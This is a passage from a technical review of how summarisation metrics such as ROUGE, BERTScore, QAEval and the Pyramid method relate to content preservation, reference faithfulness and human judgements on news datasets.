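| XSum | 35.8% | 83.5% | 95.5% | 98.5% |

ROUGE can miss content that has been reworded. One XSum article reports that "a middle-aged man and a young girl died" after a plane landed on a beach. The 21-word reference says a man and a child were killed. The quoted phrase shares only four words with the reference ("man", "and" and two instances of "a"). "Girl" and "died" don't count as matches, so the phrase's ROUGE-1 F1 is 8/29, or 0.28.

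Narayan and colleagues also tested how high a summariser can score by copying. On the DailyMail articles, the first four sentences score 40.7 on ROUGE-1 (on a scale of 0 to 100), and the best set of sentences, chosen with access to the reference, scores 55.1. On XSum, the first sentence scores 16.3 and the best single sentence only 29.8. A low score on XSum may therefore mean only that the summariser kept the article's wording.

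### Claims that the source does not support

The early audits looked for errors introduced by scraping text from the web. *Neural Text Summarization* (Kryściński, Keskar and colleagues, 2019) used simple search patterns to find references with links to other articles, placeholder text or stray HTML. It found such faults in 0.47% of CNN/DailyMail's training examples, 5.92% of its validation examples and 4.19% of its test examples. Search patterns find only the faults that someone thought to look for, and *SummEval* (2020) gives examples of others, including click-bait, dates with no context and disjointed text made by joining bullet points.

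A more serious problem is that references can contain material their sources don't support. For *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020), Maynez, Narayan and colleagues had three trained annotators check the references for 500 XSum articles. In 76.9% of the references, all three marked at least one word as unsupported by the article. In 73.1%, the reference added material from outside the article, and in 7.4% it misrepresented the article's own material.

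The main cause is how XSum was built. The references come from the top of the articles, and the sources are the rest of the text. Anything the journalist mentioned at the start and didn't repeat is therefore missing from the source. For example, one reference dates a London mayoral election to 2016, but the remaining text never gives the year. The reference is right about the year, and Maynez and colleagues assumed that the references in general were true. The 76.9% measures unfaithfulness to the source, not factual error.

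Tejaswin, Naik and Liu (2021), in *How well do you know your summarization datasets?*, labelled 200 references from each of several datasets by hand. On XSum, 55% of the references were incomplete or contained a name, date or fact missing from the source, compared with 18% on CNN/DailyMail. Their XSum figure is lower than that of Maynez and colleagues, probably because the earlier audit counted any reference with a single unsupported word. Both rates depend on judgement. Before discussion, the two people who independently labelled each example agreed on 73% of the XSum examples and 68% of the CNN/DailyMail ones.

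*MiRANews* (2021) counts individual facts instead, and finds that up to 36% are unsupported in traditional single-document datasets. Other outlets' coverage of the same events supported more than 27% of the facts in the reference summaries better than the source article did. This suggests that much of the unsupported material is background that other journalists also reported.

That makes the references better journalism than the percentages imply, but a summariser given just the article can match the missing facts only by guessing, which sometimes works. The four summarisers that Maynez and colleagues tested had learned from XSum's references, and between 73% and 79% of their summaries contained unsupported material. Their ROUGE-1 scores on the 500 articles ranged from 30.0 to 38.4. Even the lowest of these is slightly above the 29.8 that Narayan and colleagues got from the best single sentence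 in each article, although a copied sentence is almost always faithful. Much of the difference presumably comes from the summarisers' imitation of BBC introductions rather than from lucky guesses. Still, a reader who took ROUGE as a measure of preserved content would rank the summarisers that added unsupported material above the copied sentences.

Srivastava, Bhat and Pedanekar (2023), in *Hiding in Plain Sight*, found a more direct sign that guessing can raise ROUGE scores. They sorted test articles into four equal groups by ROUGE-L score and used software to check which names, dates and other entities in the reference and system summaries were missing from the article. On CNN/DailyMail, the references in the lowest-scoring group had the largest share of missing entities, 15% compared with 8% in the highest-scoring group, so some low scores were partly due to the references. On XSum the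 trend went the other way. In summaries by a system called BRIO, 40% of entities were missing from the article in the lowest-scoring group and 50% in the highest.

Srivastava and colleagues also report that references cover less of the article's key information than computer-written summaries. On CNN/DailyMail, references contained 25% to 38% of the key phrases, depending on the group, and BRIO's summaries 42% to 50%. But the software searched for the article's exact phrases, which favours systems that copy, so this is weak evidence that the references convey less.

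None of these audits covers Multi-News references, but *Multi-News+* (2024) examines the dataset's source articles. It used five language-model agents to vote on whether each article was relevant to its summary, and they rejected 27,052 of 153,091 articles, or 18%. A good summary should preserve nothing from an irrelevant article, so the share of source information preserved is a poor target for Multi-News summaries, even if it could be measured perfectly.

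### Better references

The rates above come from text collected from news sites, so they don't show how well people can summarise when asked to. *Consistency Evaluation of News Article Summaries* (2025) uses automatic checks to measure how consistent summaries are with their articles. It compares the references in XL-Sum, another collection of BBC articles, with summaries that people wrote as a high-quality benchmark. The benchmark summaries scored 0.76 on a question-answering check and 0.86 on a fact-checking one, about 0.23 higher than the XL-Sum references. The language models in the study did about as well as the benchmark.

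Some researchers now have language models write the references. *Evaluating Small Language Models for News Summarization* (2025) does so partly because an earlier study found that people preferred models' summaries to those of freelance writers up to 84% of the time. But in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026), annotators rated human references and the output of five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on scales of 1 to 5. The human summaries scored 0.17 to 0.51 higher on informativeness and faithfulness, while GPT and Claude scored 0.13 to 0.25 higher on coherence. The human lead on informativeness and faithfulness grew when people wrote new summaries for the study. Much of the overall preference for models' summaries may therefore come from their fluency, which is not a good reason to use them as the standard for content.

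Even well-written references can differ in what they include. Kryściński and colleagues asked five people to summarise each of 100 articles, which averaged about 17 sentences, and to highlight the sentences they had used. On average, at least one person highlighted 5.4 sentences per article, at least two people agreed on 1.7 of these, and at least three agreed on 0.6. More than two-thirds of the highlighted sentences were therefore chosen by only one person. When the writers had three questions to answer, at least three of them agreed on 1.4 sentences, which suggests that some of the disagreement came from not knowing what the summary was for.

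One remedy is to collect more references. According to *References Matter*, *SummEval* added ten crowdsourced references for each of 100 CNN/DailyMail test articles. But even with more references, ROUGE still doesn't measure whether the words a summary shares with them carry the same information.

### The Pyramid method

To find out, researchers need a record of which phrases mean the same thing. The Pyramid method, which Ani Nenkova and Rebecca Passonneau introduced in 2004, provides one. It produced the scores that Peyrard used to test θ. Annotators list the small statements, called content units, that the references make, and weight each unit by the number of references that convey it, in whatever words. They then mark the units that the summary conveys, add up their weights, and divide by the highest total possible for that number of units.

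Suppose four references all report that the council approved the bridge, two give the date and one gives the cost. A summary that conveys the approval and the cost gets 4 + 1 = 5 points. The highest-scoring pair of units, the approval and the date, is worth 4 + 2 = 6, so the summary scores 5/6. A summary that says the council rejected the bridge gets no points for the decision, however many words it shares with the references. The version used at TAC divides by the highest possible total for the number of units in an average reference, so a summary that conveys very little can't get a high score.

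Content units can be quite coarse. *Towards Question-Answering as an Automatic Metric for Evaluating the Content Quality* (Deutsch, Bedrax-Weiss and Roth, 2020) gives the example of a sentence reporting attacks on several churches in Baghdad, for which the annotators recorded a single unit, "several churches have been attacked", and left out the city. A Pyramid score measures how much of the references' content a summary conveys, with extra credit for what several people thought important. It doesn't measure whether the references are true to the source.

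### ROUGE and BERTScore as word alignments

Deutsch and Roth (2021), in *Understanding the Extent to which Content Quality Metrics Measure the Information Quality*, used these annotations to break down scores. Their first example compares two sentences with the reference "Federer beat Nadal yesterday". "Nadal lost to Federer" gives the same result, while "Federer and Nadal's match was close" gives different information. Each matches two of the reference's four words, the players' names, so both have a ROUGE-1 recall of 0.5.

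Deutsch and Roth treat a metric as a set of links between words. Each link (i, j, w) joins word i of the reference to word j of the summary with a weight w, and W(A) is the total weight of the links in an alignment A. In ROUGE-1, a link joins two identical words and has a weight of 1, and each word can be linked only once. W(A) is therefore M, the number of matches in the ROUGE formula.

BERTScore allows different words to match. A language model called BERT turns each word into a list of numbers that depends on the surrounding words. The similarity of two words is the cosine of the angle between their lists, which is close to 1 when the lists are similar. To calculate recall, BERTScore matches each reference word with the most similar word in the summary and averages the similarities. If a four-word reference has best-match similarities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5, recall is 0.7. To calculate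 precision, BERTScore matches each summary word with the most similar word in the reference and averages those similarities.

Deutsch and Roth then calculated what share of each alignment's weight came from links between words in the same content unit. In the TAC 2008 data, such links accounted for an average of only 25% of the ROUGE-1 score and 15% of the BERTScore. The 25% is an upper limit, because a repeated word can often be linked in more than one way, and Deutsch and Roth chose the links that gave the highest share.

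The gap between 25% and 15% doesn't necessarily make BERTScore the worse metric. BERTScore pairs every word of the reference with a word in the summary, even when there is no good counterpart, and these weak pairs add to the total. ROUGE counts only exact matches.

### Topic words, stopwords and statements

Deutsch and Roth's other test didn't need human annotation, so they could also run it on CNN/DailyMail, using summaries from two abstractive systems. Software identified the grammatical role of each word, and they sorted the matches into three groups:

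- Stopwords are function words such as "the" and "on".
- Topic words include nouns, verbs, adjectives, names, numbers and all the words in noun phrases.
- Predicate-argument tuples consist of a verb together with its subject, its object or both. To count, all the words in the tuple must match and must have the same grammatical relation in both texts.

The tuples stand for information, since they link someone or something to an action. The table gives the percentage of each score that came from each group.

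| Type of match | ROUGE-1, TAC 2008 | BERTScore, TAC 2008 | ROUGE-1, CNN/DailyMail | BERTScore, CNN/DailyMail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic words | 70.6 | 57.9 | 75.0 | 59.2 |
| Stopwords | 54.6 | 32.4 | 48.4 | 28.7 |
| Predicate-argument tuples | 2.2 | 0.9 | 6.7 | 3.2 |

The ROUGE-1 percentages for CNN/DailyMail add up to 130 because one word can belong to several groups. For example, "The council approved the bridge on Monday" and the false version with "rejected" share six words. Five are topic words, because they are in noun phrases ("the council", "the bridge" and "Monday"), and three are stopwords ("on" and both uses of "the"). Each "the" is in both groups, so topic words account for 83% of the matches and stopwords for 50%. Tuples account for none, because the verbs differ. In the CNN/DailyMail figures, topic words and stopwords alone add up to 123%, so at least 23% of the matches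 were in both groups. The tuples also overlap with the topic words, because verbs, subjects and objects all count as topic words.

Deutsch and Roth conclude that ROUGE and BERTScore mostly measure whether two summaries discuss the same topics, rather than how much information they share.

### How much the small percentages prove

The 6.7% figure underestimates shared information. Exact matching misses paraphrases, so "Nadal lost to Federer" shares no tuple with "Federer beat Nadal". It also misses partial paraphrases. In one of Deutsch and Roth's examples, Reese runs in one text and sprints in the other, and "Reese" counts only as a topic word because the verbs don't match. Noun phrases can carry information too. Deutsch and Roth acknowledge that "the Turkish journalist" gives the journalist's nationality without a verb, although they doubt that adding more kinds of tuple would change the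 results much.

Stopwords carry little of a summary's information, but they make up 48.4% of matches and so also lower the tuples' share. If we exclude them, tuples could account for up to 13% of the remaining matches.

Even a perfect summary would get only part of its score from tuples. If it repeated "The council approved the bridge on Monday" exactly, the tuple of "council", "approved" and "bridge" would supply three of the seven matches. The other four words would count as shared topic or stopwords, although the two texts would contain the same information.

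In the first version of *Understanding the Extent to which Summarization Evaluation Metrics Measure the Information Quality* (Deutsch and Roth, 2020), the two CNN/DailyMail systems had an average ROUGE-1 F1 of about 40.5, while their average F1 for verbs paired with their subjects was 11. These pairs supplied 3.8% of the ROUGE-1 matches. If they had matched as often as words in general, they would have supplied about 14%, which is a more realistic estimate of the ceiling on their share. The 3.8% is therefore low partly because few words in any text belong to such pairs.

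But the same figures also support Deutsch and Roth. F1 was about 30 for verbs alone and about 31 for subjects alone. If verbs and their subjects matched independently, both would match about 9% of the time, a little below the 11% observed. This estimate is rough because it uses averages, and paraphrase lowers all the figures, but it suggests that the systems matched verbs and subjects almost as if they were separate keywords.

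### QAEval

If matching words is the problem, one alternative is to ask whether the summary answers questions about the reference. QAEval, the metric that Deutsch, Bedrax-Weiss and Roth proposed, does this in four steps:

1. Software picks out the short noun phrases in the reference, such as "several churches" and "Baghdad".
2. A language model writes a question that each phrase answers. For "Baghdad", the question might be where several churches have been attacked.
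3. Another model looks for the answer in the summary. It can also decide that the summary doesn't contain one, in which case the question scores 0.
4. A formula compares the answer with the original phrase, either requiring an exact match or calculating F1 from the words they share. The final score is the average over all the questions.

One of the researchers tested whether noun phrases were a good basis for questions by writing 801 questions by hand for 20 reference summaries. Questions about short noun phrases covered 91% of the content units that Pyramid annotators had found, compared with 57% for questions about named entities only. About a fifth of the noun-phrase questions asked for details that the content units omitted, such as where attacks took place.

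QAEval also defines an alignment by linking each phrase in the reference to an answer in the summary, so Deutsch and Roth could repeat their content-unit test. On TAC 2008, an average of 42% of the QAEval score came from matching units. Matching units supplied at least half of the score for 46% of summaries, compared with 4% for ROUGE and none for BERTScore. Even perfect answers probably wouldn't bring the average to 100%, because some questions concern details outside the units.

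On TAC 2008, the summaries contained answers to only 14% of the questions, and QAEval's question-answering model was bad at identifying which ones, with an F1 of 52 compared with 92 on the dataset used to train it. QAEval also has ROUGE's difficulty with paraphrase, though on a smaller scale. For questions that both the model and a human annotator marked as answerable, the annotator accepted 84% of the model's answers, but exact matching accepted only 31%. For example, one reference referred to "the February assassination" and the model answered with the killing of Lebanon's former prime minister Rafiq Hariri, which was correct but shared almost no words with the expected phrase.

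These errors tend to cancel out over many questions. QAEval uses about 110 questions per summary on TAC 2008, and over 5,000 per system. With exact matching, its system-level correlation with assessors' ratings was 0.93, higher than 0.83 for ROUGE-2 and 0.90 for the Pyramid method. At the summary level, its correlation was only 0.33, compared with 0.46 for the F1 version of QAEval and 0.48 for ROUGE-2.

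QAEval takes its questions from the reference, so it can't correct for a reference that omits something important or adds something unsupported. Metrics that take their questions or facts from the source avoid that limitation.

### Tracking information without being made of it

Even if little of a ROUGE score comes from matching statements, the score may still correlate with how much information the summary and the reference share. Deutsch and Roth also examined this correlation.

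On TAC 2008, ROUGE-1 and BERTScore both had a summary-level correlation of 0.59 with Pyramid scores. ROUGE-2 had 0.58, and most of the other metrics tested were between 0.57 and 0.63. The exceptions were MeMoG at 0.52 and PyrEval, an automated version of the Pyramid method, at 0.35. A correlation of 0.59 means that ROUGE-1 accounts for about a third of the variation in Pyramid scores among summaries of the same articles.

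Most of the other metrics correlated more strongly with ROUGE-1 than with Pyramid scores. For METEOR, which also matches words, the figures were 0.91 and 0.63. Deutsch and Roth take this as strong but indirect evidence that the other metrics are no better than ROUGE at measuring information. The inference is reasonable for metrics that work in similar ways, but the correlations don't show whether two metrics agree because they share errors or because they pick up the same useful signal.

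QAEval gets 42% of its score from matching content units, compared with 25% for ROUGE and 15% for BERTScore, yet its correlation with Pyramid scores was only 0.57. So in this test, the share of a score that came from matching information didn't predict how well the score tracked information. QAEval's mistakes in answering questions and checking the answers probably explain some of this. In a trial with four systems and ten sets of articles, having people do both steps raised QAEval's summary-level correlation with assessors' ratings from 0.31 to 0.58, but the sample was too small for the difference to be statistically significant.

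Deutsch and Roth computed ROUGE on noun phrases alone. At system level, this score correlated at 0.79 with assessors' ratings, compared with 0.80 for full ROUGE. At summary level, the correlations were 0.45 and 0.49. Noun phrases name people, places and things but reveal little about who did what to whom, so full ROUGE's high correlation on this benchmark is poor evidence that it measures what a summary states.

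This is likely because TAC systems were mostly extractive. When a system copies a sentence containing the right nouns, it usually gets the right verb as well, so a summary on the right topic tends to have the right information. Abstractive systems can attach the right names to the wrong events, and rewording makes matching less reliable. Tejaswin and colleagues found that on CNN/DailyMail, automatic metrics agreed best with human content-unit scores when the reference was extractive, and much less when it paraphrased the article or drew inferences from it.

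Maynez and colleagues give an example of an abstractive error in a summary of an article about Zac Goldsmith winning the Conservative nomination for mayor of London. One system's summary begins "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith has been elected as the new mayor of London", which gets the party, the first name and the result wrong. Its ROUGE-1 score was 45.7, well above that system's average of 30.0. However, of the five computer-written summaries of the article, the one with the highest ROUGE-1 score, 66.7, correctly reported that Goldsmith would contest the election.

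## How ROUGE compares with human judgements of content

Regardless of how ROUGE is calculated, it could still rank summaries as people do. Researchers test this by comparing ROUGE scores with human judgements of content.

Some studies count how many of a reference's content units appear in the summary, as the Pyramid method does. Others collect relevance ratings, for which people read the source and score, usually from 1 to 5, how well the summary selects its important content. Neither measures how much of the source's information the summary preserves, because the count covers only what is in the reference, and a relevance rating should go down if the summary includes minor details, even accurate ones.

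### Counting content units

Until 2020, most tests of ROUGE used summaries from the old DUC and TAC competitions. Bhandari and colleagues collected judgements on newer systems in a dataset called REALSumm. It covers 25 systems, 11 extractive and 14 abstractive, that each summarised the same 100 CNN/DailyMail articles. The researchers split each reference into content units, about ten on average. For each summary, four crowd workers marked the units they could infer from it. For each article, the researchers discarded the answers of the worker who disagreed most with the others, then took the majority view.

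One of the references reports Bayern Munich's 6–1 win over Porto in the Champions League. It contains 13 units, and the workers found seven of them in the summary by a system called BART, for a score of 0.54. The summary omits that Bayern had reached the semi-finals, but it includes the stadium's name, the age of the goalscorer Thomas Müller and the fact that his scoring record dated from 1992, when the tournament took its current form. These facts did not raise its score because they are not in the reference.

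ROUGE agreed well with the annotators' counts. In their 2022 study, Deutsch and colleagues found a system-level rank correlation (Kendall's τ) of 0.73 between the two on REALSumm, which means ROUGE and the annotators ranked about 87% of pairs of systems in the same order, ignoring ties. Bhandari and colleagues found that ROUGE-2 was the best of eight metrics at ranking the full set of systems, and the ROUGE family was also best at comparing summaries of the same article.

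On TAC, the best metrics had instead been a version of the Jensen-Shannon divergence and MoverScore, which compares language-model representations of words. For the extractive systems in REALSumm, MoverScore had a system-level correlation of only 0.05 but a summary-level correlation of 0.74. Averaging over articles usually raises a metric's correlation with human judgements, but here the systems' averages may have been too similar to rank, because two systems can extract very different sentences from one article and still be about equally good over a hundred articles.

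Liu, Fabbri and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Gold Standard*, ran a larger test of the same kind. Their dataset, RoSE, covers 12 systems on CNN/DailyMail, eight on XSum and eight on SamSum, a collection of chat conversations. The main test used 500 texts from each of these three sources. The researchers wrote the content units themselves, and three crowd workers checked which units each summary contained. Agreement among the workers was 0.75 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.66 for REALSumm. The table gives the rank correlation between ROUGE recall and the share of units found.

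| Metric | CNN/DailyMail, system | CNN/DailyMail, summary | XSum, system | XSum, summary | SamSum, system | SamSum, summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.79 | 0.47 | 0.71 | 0.29 | 0.93 | 0.44 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.76 | 0.45 | 0.64 | 0.27 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.88 | 0.45 | 0.64 | 0.26 | 0.93 | 0.42 |

The difference between the system-level figures is smaller than it looks, because eight systems make only 28 pairs. ROUGE-1 put 24 of those pairs in the right order on XSum and 27 on SamSum. The summary-level figures deserve more weight because they are averages over hundreds of texts. For two summaries of the same CNN/DailyMail article, ROUGE-1 matched the annotators' judgement of which had more of the reference's content roughly 73% of the time. On XSum it was 65%, and guessing would get 50%.

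Liu and colleagues suggest that ROUGE agrees less with human judgements on XSum because the dataset's references have more complex structures. The references also reword the source heavily, which is probably another reason. Their many unsupported claims are a less likely cause. The annotators took their content units from the references, errors included, so a summary that repeated an unsupported claim gained on both ROUGE and the human score.

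Two systems can also get similar ROUGE F1 scores while preserving different amounts of content. On CNN/DailyMail, the systems GSum and GLOBAL had ROUGE-1 F1 scores of 45.5 and 45.2, but GSum's summaries contained 44% of the content units and GLOBAL's contained 36%. GSum's summaries were longer, averaging 78 words to GLOBAL's 56. The extra words covered more of the reference's content but also included more words that the reference lacked, and the two effects nearly cancelled out in F1. That balance may be right if readers want short summaries, but it means we can't tell from F1 which system preserved more.

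### Rating relevance

For *SummEval*, three experts and five crowd workers rated 16 systems' summaries of 100 CNN/DailyMail articles. They scored each summary from 1 to 5 for relevance, coherence, fluency and consistency (faithfulness to the article). Relevance meant selecting important content from the source, with penalties for redundancy and excess information.

People find rating a summary's content harder than checking it for a list of facts. Agreement among the experts was only 0.41 at first, and rose to 0.71 after a second round in which they reviewed their largest disagreements and could see each other's scores. The crowd workers' average ratings had almost no correlation with the experts'. Kryściński and colleagues had earlier found only weak correlations between ROUGE and ratings by ordinary English speakers for 13 systems, which may have been due as much to the raters as to ROUGE.

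The system-level τ between ROUGE and the experts' relevance ratings was 0.41 for ROUGE-1, 0.29 for ROUGE-2 and 0.24 for ROUGE-L. These are much lower than the REALSumm and RoSE figures, even though *SummEval* computed ROUGE with 11 references per article. The Bottom-Up system had a ROUGE-1 score of 41.2 and an average relevance rating of 3.38. Copying the first three sentences of each article produced a lower ROUGE-1 score, 39.9, but a higher relevance rating, 4.14. The experts rated the original CNN/DailyMail references 3.77 for relevance, lower than ten of the systems.

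ROUGE-1 correlated more strongly with consistency (τ = 0.53) than with relevance, even though it doesn't use the source. *SummEval* attributes this to the systems' copying from the article. Long runs of copied words match the reference more often, and they are also nearly always true to the article. If so, the correlation should disappear among systems that reword more, and later ratings show that it does on XSum.

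Relevance ratings also have problems. Liu and colleagues had crowd workers rate summaries from the 12 CNN/DailyMail systems under three instructions: rate the summary without seeing the article, rate how well it covers the article's important information, and rate its similarity to the reference. The systems' average coverage ratings had a correlation of 0.93 with the ratings from workers who hadn't seen the article, 0.88 with summary length, and −0.25 with the ratings for similarity to the reference.

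Longer summaries can cover more, so the link with length doesn't prove bias. But someone who hasn't seen an article can't know what a summary of it has left out. The 0.93 suggests that the workers who did have the article mostly rated how informative the summary looked. ROUGE-1 F1 had a τ of 0.84 with the similarity ratings and −0.21 with the coverage ratings. The same scores for the same systems therefore had either a strong positive or a weak negative correlation with human ratings, depending on the instructions to the workers.

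### When ROUGE ranks summarisers correctly

REALSumm and *SummEval* both used 100 articles from CNN/DailyMail, but ROUGE's system-level correlation with human judgements was 0.73 on REALSumm and about 0.4 on *SummEval*. Part of the gap is presumably because REALSumm's annotators checked summaries for content units taken from the reference, which ROUGE also uses, whereas the *SummEval* experts compared each summary with the article.

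Chance could account for a lot of the rest. In *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics Using Resampling Methods*, Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2021) used bootstrapping to calculate confidence intervals. They repeatedly resampled the systems and articles with replacement, recalculated the correlation each time, and took the middle 95% of the results as the interval. For ROUGE-2's system-level τ, the interval was 0.49 to 0.74 on TAC 2008, which has 58 systems, and −0.09 to 0.84 on *SummEval*. By their calculation, ROUGE-2 might misorder anywhere from 9% to 54% of pairs of systems like those in *SummEval*. They think the truth is unlikely to be at either extreme, but the data don't rule out that ROUGE-2 does no better than random guessing.

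The choice of systems mattered more than the choice of articles. Deutsch, Dror and Roth split REALSumm into two halves with different systems and articles. They used one half to calculate confidence intervals for the correlation between the metric QAEval and human judgements, then checked them against the other half. Intervals that allowed for variation in both systems and articles included the other half's correlation 94% of the time, compared with 68% for intervals that allowed only for variation in articles. A correlation measured on one collection of systems is therefore an unreliable guide to the correlation on another, even with plenty of articles.

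They also point out that REALSumm's articles were deliberately picked across the range of metric scores, while SummEval's were picked at random. They think this gave REALSumm a wider mix of good and bad summaries, which are easier to tell apart, and that SummEval is closer to what researchers meet in practice.

A wide spread of quality among the systems has the same effect. Bhandari and colleagues recalculated the correlations using only the systems with the best human scores. On TAC 2009, ROUGE-2's correlation turned negative once fewer than 50 systems remained. Much of its success on the older data must have come from giving the worst systems low scores. Among REALSumm's abstractive systems, however, ROUGE-2 remained highly correlated with human scores no matter how few of the top systems they kept. Every metric correlated poorly with human scores when they mixed top extractive and abstractive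 systems.

RoSE's 12 CNN/DailyMail systems make 66 pairs, which Liu and colleagues divided into six groups of 11 by the difference between the two systems' content-unit scores. The reported correlations imply that ROUGE-1 ranked six of the 11 closest pairs correctly, nine of the next 11 and all of the other 44. Its overall τ was therefore 0.79 even though it did little better than chance on the closest pairs.

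Researchers mostly compare systems with similar ROUGE scores. In the papers that Deutsch and colleagues surveyed for their 2022 study, the average improvement on CNN/DailyMail was 0.5 ROUGE-1 points. Among pairs of systems that differed by no more than that, the correlation between ROUGE and human judgement was 0.08 on SummEval and 0.0 on REALSumm. These correlations come from few pairs (about 24 for SummEval), and the human scores may be too imprecise to distinguish such similar systems. Liu and colleagues estimate that a study with 100 articles, the usual upper limit in human evaluations, has about a 20% chance of detecting a real difference between systems that are one or two points apart on ROUGE-1 recall.

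There is still a reasonable case for using ROUGE. Deutsch and colleagues accept that it usually ranks systems correctly when they are five to ten points apart, and that a long series of small gains probably adds up to real improvement, even if some of the gains are noise. The alternatives were not clearly better either. In the 2021 tests, only QAEval and BERTScore beat ROUGE by a statistically significant margin in several settings. On RoSE's CNN/DailyMail summaries, a method that used an early version of GPT-4 to grade the content reached a summary-level correlation of 0.27, compared with 0.47 for ROUGE-1, though this is weak evidence about how well today's models would grade.

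### Language models with low scores

ROUGE got one comparison wrong by far more than five points. *News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3* (Goyal, Li and Durrett, 2022) compared three systems on 100 CNN and 100 BBC articles from 2022. GPT-3, OpenAI's language model, received only a one-line instruction giving the number of sentences. BRIO was trained on thousands of reference summaries from CNN/DailyMail or XSum, and T0 was trained on both datasets among many other tasks. Three readers per article chose the best and worst summaries according to what they would like to see while browsing the web.

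By majority vote, GPT-3 wrote the best summary for 58% of the CNN articles, BRIO for 36% and T0 for 8% (ties were possible). For the BBC articles, the figures were 57% for GPT-3, 20% for BRIO and 30% for T0. Goyal and colleagues also computed ROUGE on 500 older articles from each standard dataset. On the older CNN articles, GPT-3 scored 31.9 on ROUGE-1 and BRIO scored 38.5. On XSum, GPT-3 scored 28.8 and BRIO scored 49.7.

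BRIO's advantage came largely from learning to write like the references. T0's scores support this. It had trained on three of the four datasets and beat GPT-3 on all three, for example by 44.2 to 28.8 in ROUGE-1 on XSum. On Newsroom, the one dataset it hadn't trained on, it lost by 25.6 to 27.4.

But the readers' votes don't prove that GPT-3 preserved more information. Goyal and colleagues deliberately didn't define quality, and all three readers agreed on GPT-3 for fewer than 30% of the articles. On CNN articles, GPT-3's summaries had fewer names, dates and figures per hundred words than BRIO's, although Goyal and colleagues thought GPT-3's gave a fuller overview. On BBC articles, readers who disliked BRIO's summaries often complained of misleading or incorrect information, which is a matter of faithfulness.

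In a small comparison in RoSE, workers gave GPT-3's summaries the highest rating for covering the article, 3.76 out of 5, and gave the references the lowest, 2.94. Workers who hadn't seen the article also rated GPT-3's summaries highest. Yet these summaries contained only 27% of the reference's content units, the fewest of the four systems tested, while BRIO's contained 43%. GPT-3's summaries were slightly longer than BRIO's, so length doesn't explain the shortfall. GPT-3's lower ROUGE scores therefore correctly reflected that its summaries reproduced less of the reference, but they don't show that the summaries reproduced less of the article or less of what readers wanted.

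*Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization* (Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues, 2023) tested whether poor reference summaries explained ROUGE's weak agreement with human ratings. Crowd workers rated summaries of 100 articles from each of two datasets, CNN/DailyMail and XSum. The summaries came from ten language models in various set-ups and two systems trained on the datasets. On CNN/DailyMail, ROUGE-L had a system-level Kendall's τ of 0.72 with relevance and 0.54 with faithfulness. On XSum, τ was 0.30 with relevance and −0.27 with faithfulness, so systems with higher ROUGE-L scores tended to be rated less faithful.

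The workers judged only 37% of the XSum references faithful to their articles, compared with 97% of the summaries by the best version of GPT-3. When the researchers showed that model five XSum references as examples, its faithfulness fell to 77%. The model seems to have copied the references' style, including the addition of facts missing from the articles. Coherence was the one quality on which XSum's references did fairly well, and ROUGE-L's correlation with human ratings of coherence was 0.71. Zhang and colleagues sensibly conclude that a reference-based metric can reward a quality only if the references have it.

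On CNN/DailyMail, ROUGE-L still gave higher scores to the two systems trained on the dataset. Among the language models, however, a lead of more than 0.05 (five points on the 100-point scale) usually meant better human ratings. Large gaps therefore tend to match human ratings when the systems are of the same kind, but not when only one has learned to imitate the references.

There is evidence that better references bring ROUGE closer to human judgements. *Evaluating Small Language Models for News Summarization* replaced the original references with summaries by two large language models and recalculated the correlations using Zhang and colleagues' ratings. On XSum, ROUGE-L's τ with relevance rose from 0.26 to 0.71 with references by one model and 0.63 with references by the other, but its correlation with coherence fell from 0.68 to 0.50 and 0.37. On CNN/DailyMail, τ with relevance rose from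 0.67 to 0.78 with both. The gains on the *SummEval* ratings were small, from 0.37 to 0.45 at most. Since most of the systems that Zhang and colleagues rated were themselves language models, some of the improvement may reflect shared style rather than shared content.

References written by skilled people would avoid that circularity, but people disagree about what makes a good reference. Zhang and colleagues hired freelance writers to summarise 100 of the articles. Annotators as a group rated the best GPT-3 model's summaries as comparable to the writers', even though the model copied much more of the article's wording. Individual annotators had consistent preferences, however, some for the model and some for the writers. Opinion still hasn't settled, as *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* later found human summaries more informative.

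### One source, different readers

Some of that disagreement may be legitimate, because people read summaries for different purposes. *Information Satisfaction* (Cachola, Kriz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a paper on mRNA vaccines. A biomedical researcher may want the methods and statistics, while a family doctor wants to know what to tell patients. A good summary for one would score lower against a reference written for the other.

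Twenty volunteers, including researchers, nurses and undergraduates, took part. Each described their expertise and purpose, then asked up to eight questions from their own work. For each question, the system retrieved ten abstracts of scientific papers. Two language models, Llama-3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3.1, each summarised the abstracts twice, once with the volunteer's profile and once without. The volunteer compared the four summaries in a knockout tournament, judging which better met their need for information. This produced 420 comparisons over 140 questions.

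Every summary for a given question drew on the same ten abstracts, so differences in the sources can't explain readers' choices. DeepSeek beat Llama in 73% of their first-round comparisons. The reader's profile also mattered, but less. In the final round, readers preferred the summary written with their profile 63% of the time, excluding ties. After adjusting for model and round, the odds that a DeepSeek summary with the profile would beat one without it were 1.86 to 1 (95% interval 1.01 to 3.42), so the effect could be large or close to nothing. In first-round comparisons between summaries by the same model, readers preferred the profile version 57% of the time, which was not statistically significant.

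ROUGE scores barely agreed with the readers' judgements, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.08 for ROUGE-1, 0.12 for ROUGE-2 and 0.03 for ROUGE-L. But this was hardly a fair test, because the reference was just the titles of the ten papers joined together. A summary could answer the reader's question perfectly and still share few words with the titles. The result shows how ROUGE performs without a real reference, but not how it would perform with a good one written for that reader.

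SummaQA, which checks whether a summary answers questions about its source, reached an agreement of only 0.17 with readers, even though it used the abstracts themselves. Cachola and colleagues also had two language models, Llama-3.3-70B and the much smaller Prometheus-7B, grade the summaries. Their scores for relevance, informativeness and other qualities reached an agreement of at most 0.16 with readers. These models are well behind the best available in late 2026, and stronger ones might do better. Telling the models who the reader was didn't help. When the researchers had each model list the information that this particular reader would need and check how much of it the summary supplied, agreement was slightly below chance, at −0.15 and −0.09. The needs the models listed for a nurse or a materials scientist evidently differed from what that person thought they needed to know.

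## ROUGE and mutual information compared on CNN/DailyMail, XSum and Multi-News

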